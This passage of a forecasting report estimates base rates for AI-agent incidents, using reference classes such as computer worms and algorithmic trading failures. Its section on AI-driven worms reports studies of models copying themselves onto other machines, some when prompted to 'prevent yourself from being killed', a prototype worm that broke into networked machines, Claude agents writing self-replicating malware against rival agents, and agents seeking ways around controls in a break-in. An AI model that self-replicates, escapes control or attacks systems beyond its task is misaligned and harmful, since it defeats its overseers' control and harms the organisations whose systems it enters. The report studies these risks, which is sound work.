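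| An adversary | An opponent adapts to defences, so past rates may not last | No outside attacker, but the agents themselves looked for ways around controls |
| Human ability to stop it | This often separates a near miss from a serious incident | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face a week after the main attack ended |
| Reporting | A base rate can include only known events | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days |

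Reporting belongs on the list, even though it does not cause the incident, because two classes with the same true rate can have very different recorded rates. Airlines and software companies, for example, differ in how often they disclose failures.

These features suggest several candidates. Computer worms share the spread and the coupling. Failures of trading algorithms, which trade without waiting for a person, share the speed and help show whether people can stop a system in time. Industrial accidents have a long record, including near misses, and driverless cars are AI systems whose exposure companies measure in miles. Worms probably match the July break-in most closely, but a person writes a worm's code in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes. The forecaster should make this comparison before looking up the rates, because it is easy to find reasons for choosing a class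 once you know it gives the answer you prefer.

### Structured analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposed a formal way to collect similar cases from experts. An administrator describes the new situation and recruits people who are likely to know of comparable ones, preferably from direct experience. Each expert lists analogies, rates how similar they are, and matches their outcomes to the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator then derives the forecast, so experts can't adjust it to fit their own opinion. *Demand Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes a version in which the administrator takes the outcome of each expert's top-rated analogy and uses the median or most common one as the forecast.

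In the test, experts predicted what the parties decided in eight real conflicts, including union disputes and a hostile takeover attempt. Without structured analogies, they were right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing or the 29% that students achieved, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right. The figure was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though these people may simply have known more about such conflicts.

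Green and Armstrong later said the method reduced error by 41%, but that figure seems to apply only to that best group. In that group, 40% of forecasts were wrong, compared with 68% for unaided experts. Of all forecasts made with the method, 54% were wrong, a reduction of about a fifth.

A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to forecast the uptake of two new government programmes in an EU country. One subsidised students' laptops and the other taught parents about internet safety. No similar programme had existed there. The twenty experts who used a simplified version, making the final forecasts themselves, were 8.4% more accurate than experts who used no method. These twenty recalled only one analogy each on average.

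Five other experts met in a restaurant, discussed their analogies and agreed on forecasts that were 54.4% more accurate. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single group of five, and Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help. Discussion may help most when each person can think of only one case.

None of these tests involved rare accidents, where the method is particularly weak because people remember the system that failed and forget the thousands of similar systems that ran without trouble. If every expert's closest analogy to a new agent is a famous disaster, the method will predict a disaster every time. Choosing analogies from a complete database would help. Green and Armstrong describe a similar approach in a study of 19 unreleased films, where raters picked comparable films from a database and the resulting revenue forecasts had less than half the error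 of two statistical models. For agent incidents, it makes sense to ask experts which classes are relevant and then count every case in those classes, including those where nothing went wrong.

### Narrow and broad classes

A narrow class may contain too few cases, and a broad one may have the wrong rate. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* illustrates this with a forecast about Joe Biden's presidency. Assassins ended four of 58 presidential terms, or about 7%. Only one of those killings came after day 288 of a term, the point Biden had reached, which gives 1.7%. The paper's estimate is 3.5%, a subjective choice between the two.

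An invented example shows when each kind of class is better. A company wants to know how likely an agent is to attack something outside the permitted targets during a security test. It has records of 12 tests with very similar agents and 2,000 tests by human testers, who went outside the permitted targets in 2% of them. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) of each estimate, in percentage points, for different true rates among the agents.

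| Class | Typical error if the true rate is 6% | Typical error if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tests with similar agents | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 60 tests with similar agents | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 tests by people | 4.0 | 18.0 |

If agents' true rate is 6%, the human record is always off by about four points because people behave differently from agents. Estimates from 12 agent tests are right on average, but any one set of 12 can be well off. No incidents would give an estimate of 0%, one would give 8%, and two would give 17%. The company would therefore do better with the human record until it has about 35 agent tests. If agents' true rate is 20%, however, even 12 agent tests are better than the human record.

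The company doesn't know the true rate, so it can't use such a table to find the best choice. It can still judge how far off the broad class is likely to be, and in which direction, by comparing causal features, such as whether a tester can recognise that a target belongs to a real company, as humans usually can. It also needs to count independent cases, so an attack by hundreds of agents that influence each other counts as one case for most purposes.

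### Objections to reference classes for AI

The most common objection is that people choose the class that gives the answer they already believe. Critics call it "reference class tennis" when two sides keep answering each other's classes with new ones. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) made an early version of this objection about predicting when advanced AI would arrive. He argued that an outside view needs cases that come from nearly the same process and don't influence each other. He thought looser analogies don't qualify, and that people tend to pick them after deciding what the result should be.

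One response is to publish the whole list of classes. Freitas-Groff did this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* for the risk that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction or take over resources. The table shows the 50-year results for the classes that bear on extinction. Each class contains several estimates, some given less weight because Freitas-Groff trusted them less.

| Class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
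|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more intelligent one appeared | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Other known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, so someone could support almost any conclusion by choosing a single class. Freitas-Groff concedes this but argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the list shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The high number depends on comparing AI with the effect of humans on other animals, so someone who disagrees can dispute that comparison instead of the final probability.

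Publishing the choices also makes errors easier to find. For AI systems so far, Freitas-Groff gives a second average, the geometric mean, as 0.139%, which must be an error because it is higher than the largest estimate in the class. He calls the work rough and the numbers only a starting point. They are also a poor guide to agent incidents because they concern a far more extreme outcome, but the format would work equally well for worms, trading failures and industrial accidents. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends either using the simplest class available or averaging over many ways of defining the class, so that no single choice decides the forecast.

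Daniel Kokotajlo makes a different complaint in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead, though he doesn't object to reference classes themselves. He had heard people use the phrase for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction, among other things. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and the evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't apply to the other uses. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on fewer cases and weaker similarities.

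By that standard, forecasters must rely largely on analogy for new agent incidents. They can test a class by checking whether the new event differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from each other. An AI agent that spreads through a company's network would probably fail this test against a class of computer worms, since worms resemble each other more than they resemble an agent. The worm record can still suggest how quickly such an event might grow, but its base rate is less reliable than one from a class that passes.

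The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, arguing that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class and that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities for it. They write that past inventions, animal extinctions and deadly accidents provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In their view, the difference is one of degree, and a class is useful to the extent that the same kind of process produced its cases and the new event. Coin tosses are at the most useful end of the scale, followed by car accidents, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, then geopolitical events, and then AI extinction.

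Smaller agent incidents rank better on this scale. Agents have already deleted files, leaked data and entered other organisations' systems, and the next such case will probably come from a similar process. There are enough reports to fit statistical models, and *AI Incident Forecasting* used the AI Incident Database to predict that reported incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within five years. It did not forecast incidents per agent run. Agents also change much faster than cars and drivers, so a rate from 2025 may already be out of date. When converted to yearly probabilities, the Metaculus forecasts of unauthorised access ranged from 20% to 57%, a much wider spread than the 20% difference for car accidents.

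Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records is also weaker for common incidents. They imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never gives an answer below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse than one who reports the true probabilities, so overstating tiny risks could go undetected indefinitely. But for events with a 20% or 50% chance each year, a few hundred resolved questions can reveal a serious bias.

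Their objection is also specific to public policy. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reject its reasoning, so it must be able to justify the forecast it relies on. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A company deciding whether to cut a test network off from the internet can act on a rough estimate, because the precaution costs little compared with a break-in.

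The argument regains much of its strength for very large losses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for asteroid impacts bigger than any on record, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody has established a comparable relationship for agent incidents. Hundreds of deleted databases can give a reasonable estimate of how often agents will delete databases, but they are much less useful for estimating the chance of a $100 million loss, which might require agents to spread between companies in a way that none of the smaller cases involved.

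## Computer worms as a reference class

Computer worms spread over a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. They are a well-documented example of a software problem that starts on one machine and causes losses for thousands of organisations.

### The record since 1988

Worms began as a research tool. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, describes five worms that two Xerox researchers wrote in 1982 for harmless jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers dropped the idea when they realised how much damage a malfunctioning worm could do. In November 1988, Robert Morris released the first worm to cause widespread disruption, a 99-line program that overloaded computers across the United States.

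The table lists the best-known outbreaks since then. Its last row covers package worms, which infect the packages of shared code that programmers download from public repositories such as npm.

| Worm | Began | Reach | Time taken | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | November 1988 | About 6,000 machines | About a day | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Code Red | July 2001 | Over 359,000 machines | Under 14 hours | Over $2.6 billion |
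| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | 10 minutes for over 90% of vulnerable machines | No reliable figure, but probably over $100 million |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Several million machines | Months | No reliable figure |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of machines | Days | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | No reliable count | Hours to days | Over $10 billion |
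| Package worms such as Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop | September 2025 | Hundreds of packages or more | Hours | No reliable figure |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Moore, Shannon and Brown measured Code Red directly by watching a large block of unused internet addresses and recording which machines tried to infect them. The usual figure for the Morris worm is a guess made at the time.

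Loss estimates are even weaker. The $2.6 billion estimate for Code Red includes the cost of CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same weakness in Microsoft's web server software. The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) comes from an earlier account.

Even basic counts for recent worms can differ between reports. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported over 400 infected packages on 5 August. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a figure more than three times as high. The two billion monthly installs measure exposure, or how many installations the worm might have reached, rather than how many it infected.

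### The spread equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of machines that each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that already have it, so each copy infects only *K*(1 − *a*) new ones. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

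da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

and the solution is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where *t* is the time and *T* is the moment when the worm has reached half the vulnerable machines. Early growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / *K*, or about 0.69 / *K*.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 (±1) seconds for Slammer. This makes *K* 0.693 / 8.5, or about 0.0815 per second, so each infected machine infected about five others per minute. If Slammer started on one of 75,000 vulnerable machines, *T*, the time it took to infect half of them, is ln(74,999) / 0.0815, or about 138 seconds.

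| Time since release | Infected machines in the model |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 37,500 |
| 3 minutes | 72,700 |

The model reaches 90% after 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Slammer itself took longer, though still less than 10 minutes, because its traffic used up the bandwidth it needed to spread. Many sites began blocking that traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

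The equation also assumes that nobody repairs machines during the outbreak. Code Red switched itself off on the night of 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August. The fitted value of *K* was 1.8 per hour in the first outbreak and 0.7 in the second, and Staniford and colleagues concluded that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in between. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses in the second outbreak, only 23% fewer than in the first. The logistic curve fits the shape of an outbreak well, but it isn't a reliable measure of how many machines remain vulnerable.

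### Why outbreaks differ so much in size

Exponential growth turns small differences in speed into large differences in size. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected with Code Red doubled every 37 minutes. Starting from one machine, a worm that fast infects about 8,000 machines in eight hours, while one half as fast infects about 90. If defenders need eight hours to respond, the faster worm causes a major incident, while the slower one may get little news coverage.

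Code Red shows that a small change to a worm can greatly increase its spread. The first version gave every copy the same lists of addresses to attack, so the copies kept trying the same machines and did little damage. A nearly identical version without this mistake appeared a week later and infected over 359,000 machines in a day. A forecaster looking only at the first version would have had little reason to expect the second to spread so widely.

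Losses also depend on what the worm does to each machine and who owns the machine. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and problems at an emergency call centre. Moore and colleagues thought a malicious payload would probably have made the effects far more severe. NotPetya did destroy data. Speed, reach and damage per machine multiply, so the few outbreaks that rank high on all three account for most of the total loss.

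### From scanning to stolen credentials

Very damaging worms appeared mainly between 2001 and 2004 and then in 2017. Automatic updates and firewalls that are on by default probably explain much of the gap, because they make it harder for a worm to find vulnerable machines by trying random addresses. Criminals also have less reason to release a worm that crashes networks if they can make more money by stealing data quietly. The old kind of outbreak was still possible in 2017 because many organisations had not installed a months-old patch for the weakness that WannaCry and NotPetya both used.

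Package worms get around these defences by using legitimate accounts. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes how attackers take over the account of a popular package's maintainer and publish an infected version. The worm then steals credentials from the people who install it, including those they use to publish their own packages. Patching a particular program doesn't prevent this. Some victims also risked reinfecting their rebuilt systems by using their own infected packages.

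These worms are also hard to get rid of. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that a known version of Shai-Hulud had reappeared in four package releases after 111 days. By October 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) could cite three separate campaigns that year. Worm outbreaks have therefore become more common in this setting, but there is still no well-established case of one costing $100 million. A forecaster who used the number of outbreaks to estimate the number of very large losses would get the recent trend wrong.

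### Worms driven by AI

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by patching the vulnerabilities it exploits. An AI-driven worm uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it reaches. Researchers have now demonstrated most of what such a worm would need, though often under favourable conditions.

Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves. Euronews (2026) reported on a study in which models broke into a server and installed a model there. When the task was to install files of the open model Qwen, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Xudong Pan and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 replicated themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Because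 these prompts encouraged copying, the result is a poor guide to how often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use.

Guan and colleagues went further in June 2026 and built a working prototype. Its open-weight model, which anyone can download, was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm ran copies of this model on machines it had taken over, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account. The researchers planted common security weaknesses in an isolated network of 33 machines and released the worm there 15 times. After seven days it had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network. It also read published advisories to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training data ended.

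The prototype spread much more slowly than earlier worms. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or an average of one every 38 hours. The early doublings were probably faster, since a network of 33 machines soon runs out of targets. A worm that kept doubling every 38 hours would need about 26 days to reach 75,000 machines. That would give people time to respond, but the worm could change its methods.

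In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices, and they expected a doubling time of days. In one test, a small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a larger model across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes.

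In the most disputed test, which concerned copying from machine to machine, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a closed network in four of five trials. However, the machines had an open port that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that the open port made their result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. His objection is reasonable for this test, because defenders can shut off the separate server that such a worm depends on. But it doesn't apply to Guan and colleagues' prototype, which broke into machines and ran its model on them.

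Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports another doubt, that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would attract attention. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for models that fit on a single processor. An AI worm also doesn't need a high success rate to spread. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate for a full attack in one study of such worms at about 37%. At that rate, a copy that attacked three machines would produce 1.1 new copies on average, and a worm keeps growing as long as that average stays above one.

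As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. Guan and colleagues' prototype never left its isolated environment (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). In the Hugging Face break-in, the attack spread among agents that OpenAI had already started, which differs from a model copying itself to new machines. An undisclosed case is still possible, because companies can take months to report an incident and victims may not be able to tell whether a person or a model chose each step of an attack.

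### From demonstration to outbreak

Computer worms provide two fairly clear cases for estimating how soon a real outbreak follows a demonstration. The Morris worm came six years after the Xerox worms. In August 2002, Staniford and colleagues warned that a worm could infect most vulnerable machines within minutes, and Slammer did so about five months later.

The geometric mean of the two delays, which suits numbers this far apart, is about 1.6 years. Counting from the June 2026 prototype, this suggests a first real outbreak around the start of 2028, with a range from late 2026 to 2032. Confidence in this estimate should be low because it rests on only two cases. It also leaves out demonstrations that never led to an outbreak, so it understates the delay.

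To build an AI worm, an attacker would have to redo some of Guan and colleagues' work, because they withheld important parts of their method. But attackers can already download suitable models, and those models are improving. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Attackers have also moved quickly before when they had everything they needed. Code Red's main outbreak came 31 days after the weakness it used became public.

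A first outbreak need not be an expensive one, either. Almost 13 years separate the Morris worm from Code Red.

### Rates and delays for a forecast

At least three outbreaks in the table almost certainly cost $100 million or more, namely Code Red, WannaCry and NotPetya, and Slammer probably did too. Four in the 38 years since Morris gives a rate of about 0.1 per year. That is likely to be too low, because it leaves out several worms whose losses are less certain but may well have passed $100 million. Adding Conficker, Nimda (2001), Blaster (2003) and Sasser (2004) doubles the rate to 0.2. Including viruses that spread when people opened email attachments would raise it further. **A reasonable working estimate is 0.2 per year, or one such outbreak every five years, with a range of 0.1 to 0.3.**

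The outbreaks behind this average are clustered. WannaCry and NotPetya came within weeks of each other and exploited the same weakness, so they are closer to one event than two. At 0.2 per year, we would also expect about two outbreaks of this size since mid-2017, but none is well established. Either the rate has fallen or nobody has added up the losses from newer worms.

The delay from wide adoption to the first $100 million loss depends on when we date wide adoption. Counting from 1995, when commercial use of the internet was taking off, the delay until Code Red was about six years. Counting from the Morris worm, which disrupted a much smaller network, it was almost 13 years. Package repositories had been in wide use for about a decade before Shai-Hulud, and no package worm has yet been shown to cause a $100 million loss. **Six years is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the delay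 could easily be twice as long.** It might be shorter for agents, because they run on the existing internet and people are adopting them faster.

Some features of worms carry over to agents better than these numbers do. Agents can spread a behaviour among themselves, as they did in the July break-in. Many organisations use the same few models, just as many once ran the same Microsoft server software, so one weakness can affect all of them. Agents can use stolen credentials to move between systems, much as package worms do. Slammer's speed doesn't carry over to a model that has to copy itself, because Slammer was only 376 bytes, while even a small language model takes up several gigabytes. Agents that are already running can coordinate much faster than a model can copy itself.

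The biggest difference is that worms had authors who meant them to spread, while an agent may do harm during an ordinary task. The rate of 0.2 per year reflects both how often people wrote and released worms and how often those worms succeeded. It is a reasonable starting point for attacks in which someone deliberately releases an AI-driven worm. The rate of accidents depends on how many agents are running and what they are doing, and the worm record has no data on either.

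An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the two cases may overlap. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how researchers asked three copies of a Claude model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other and kept interfering with each other's work. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to attack their rivals, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*. Because the researchers set up the conflict on purpose, the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. But it does mean a forecaster shouldn't give self-spreading accidents a probability of zero just because every major worm so far had a human author.

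## Algorithmic trading failures as a reference class

Most recorded worms were deliberate attacks. Automated trading failures are closer to the accidents an AI agent might cause, because the firms involved were usually running their own software for ordinary business. The losses are also easier to establish, because they are financial and regulators investigate the largest cases.

In automated trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Some programs carry out a person's decision, for example by splitting a large sale into thousands of small orders. Others belong to high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within fractions of a second. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that programs handled 92% of US share volume in 2019. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are not AI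 agents.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to their report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size, partly handled by people, had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

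High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the price had fallen over 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

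The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left few genuine offers to buy or sell. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Nobody has established what the Flash Crash cost. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and traders' losses were often gains for other traders. The cause is also disputed, partly because US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that day.

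### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had a much clearer cause and cost. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the old code.

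In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

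When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began running the old code, Power Peg. It kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million.

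Knight had an earlier, smaller accident of this kind in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup and Everbright

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating a $444 billion order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling, and overrode all the warnings they could. Other checks blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, and further checks suspended much of that. The trader cancelled the order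 after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

Citigroup lost $48 million, and would have passed $100 million if it had kept selling and losing money at the same pace for roughly another 15 minutes. The case may already pass that threshold if fines count, since the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024), for a total of about $126 million.

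China had a similar case in August 2013, when a trading system at Everbright Securities mistakenly placed 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of buy orders, of which 7.27 billion yuan went through (CNN, 2013). The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* puts the buying between 11:05 and 11:07 a.m. Dozens of alerts went off in those two minutes, but the orders complied with the exchange's rules. The main share index rose about 6%. If Everbright paid 6% too much for everything it bought, the mistake cost about $70 million before fines.

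Everbright then bet on a fall in prices before it disclosed the error. The regulator ruled this insider trading, according to CNN's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to count the consequences of people's response to a failure as part of the loss.

| Case | Duration | Mistaken or triggering trades | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 30 minutes | $4.1 billion sale | No reliable figure |
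| Knight, 2012 | 45 minutes | 397 million shares | Over $460 million |
| Everbright, 2013 | 2 minutes | About $1.2 billion | Probably under $100 million before fines |
| Citigroup, 2022 | 14 minutes | $1.4 billion | $48 million before fines |

### How the size threshold changes the rate

Much smaller disturbances are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 of them in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. The definition includes rises as well as crashes, and it doesn't require that anyone lost money or made a mistake.

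That is about 3,100 events a year. Only two well-documented failures since 2006 clearly cost a firm at least $100 million. One was at Knight, and the other was at the bank UBS in May 2012. Nasdaq was slow to confirm orders on Facebook's first day of trading, UBS's software kept resending them, and the bank lost about $350 million. Two cases in 21 years is roughly 0.1 a year, or about 30,000 times fewer than the small price moves.

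A forecaster can't derive the second rate from the first by assuming that a fixed share of small events becomes large. Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting over a second fitted a power law, in which frequency falls steadily with size. The fit broke down when they included the faster events, which make up most of the data. Price moves and company losses are also different measures. Knight lost its money through a great many trades, and a single 0.8% move may cost almost nothing.

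By contrast, the time limit in the definition matters little. When Henrichs and colleagues extended it from 1.5 to 2 seconds, they found only 11% more events in 2014 and 7% more in 2021.

The small events might still show how programs react to each other. Johnson and colleagues explain them with a model in which programs choose strategies based on recent price movements. If each program looks at the last three movements, the model allows only 16 strategies, so 100 programs would average about six per strategy. Programs that share a strategy buy or sell together. When strategies are this crowded, quadrupling the number of programs makes price swings about four times as large, whereas it would only double them if there were plenty of different strategies.

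Later evidence suggests that most mini flash crashes had a simpler cause than programs reacting to each other. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of them. Henrichs and colleagues found that they tend to happen when few people are offering to buy or sell. In such conditions, a fairly ordinary order from a person or a program can move the price a long way. The Flash Crash is therefore better evidence of programs reacting to each other than the thousands of mini flash crashes are.

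### Circuit breakers and pre-trade checks

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with exchanges to introduce pauses for individual shares. An official advisory committee judged that the futures exchange's five-second pause had worked well during the crash but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

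Circuit breakers mainly protect other traders from extreme prices. They do less for the firm making the mistake, because it can lose large sums on trades at fairly normal prices. Pre-trade checks protect the firm more directly by blocking a bad order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that required brokers to have such checks starting in July 2011.

Knight's failure came a year later. Its staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that the controls met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding the limit did not stop further orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). A forecaster who lowered the estimated failure rate as soon as the rule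 took effect would have done so too early.

Large failures seem to have become rarer since then. Both of the clear $100 million losses happened in 2012, and none comparable appears to have happened in the 14 years since. But two cases are too few to be confident. If the rate had stayed constant from 2006 to 2026, the chance of both falling in the first seven of those 21 years would be (1/3)², or 11%. If we also count the Flash Crash and Citigroup's loss including fines, three of the four cases fall in the first seven years. The chance of at least three doing so is also 11%. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a decline, because we chose the dividing date after seeing when the losses happened.

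Citigroup's error is stronger evidence that checks reduce the damage, since its checks blocked or suspended most of a $444 billion order. The New York desk had a limit on the total size of such orders that might have stopped the entire order, but the London desk did not.

Small price disturbances do not appear to have become rarer along with large losses. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 among 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 events on a single day, when investors who had bet against shares rushed to buy them back. Excluding those, the 2021 count is still nearly twice the 2014 count, though the two samples contain somewhat different shares.

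### Losses from AI trading agents so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known trading loss of $100 million caused by an AI agent. The most similar case was a mistaken payment rather than a bad trade. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that the bot put the loss at about $250,000, which is 1/400 of $100 million.

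Ordinary investors are increasingly exposed to AI trading agents. Finder lists five US platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, that opened to these agents in 2026, and all five leave the risk of bad investment decisions with the customer. If agents make mistakes there, the losses may be spread over many small accounts and never appear as one incident. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders, who handle much larger sums, think agents are still far from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue. The lack of a large loss so far is therefore weak evidence that trading agents are safe.

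Regulators worry most about many agents acting alike. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that traders might rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data and respond to news in similar ways (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags*). Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England had given a similar warning in June (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). These warnings describe a plausible mechanism but don't estimate how often it would cause failures.

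### Rates and delays for a forecast

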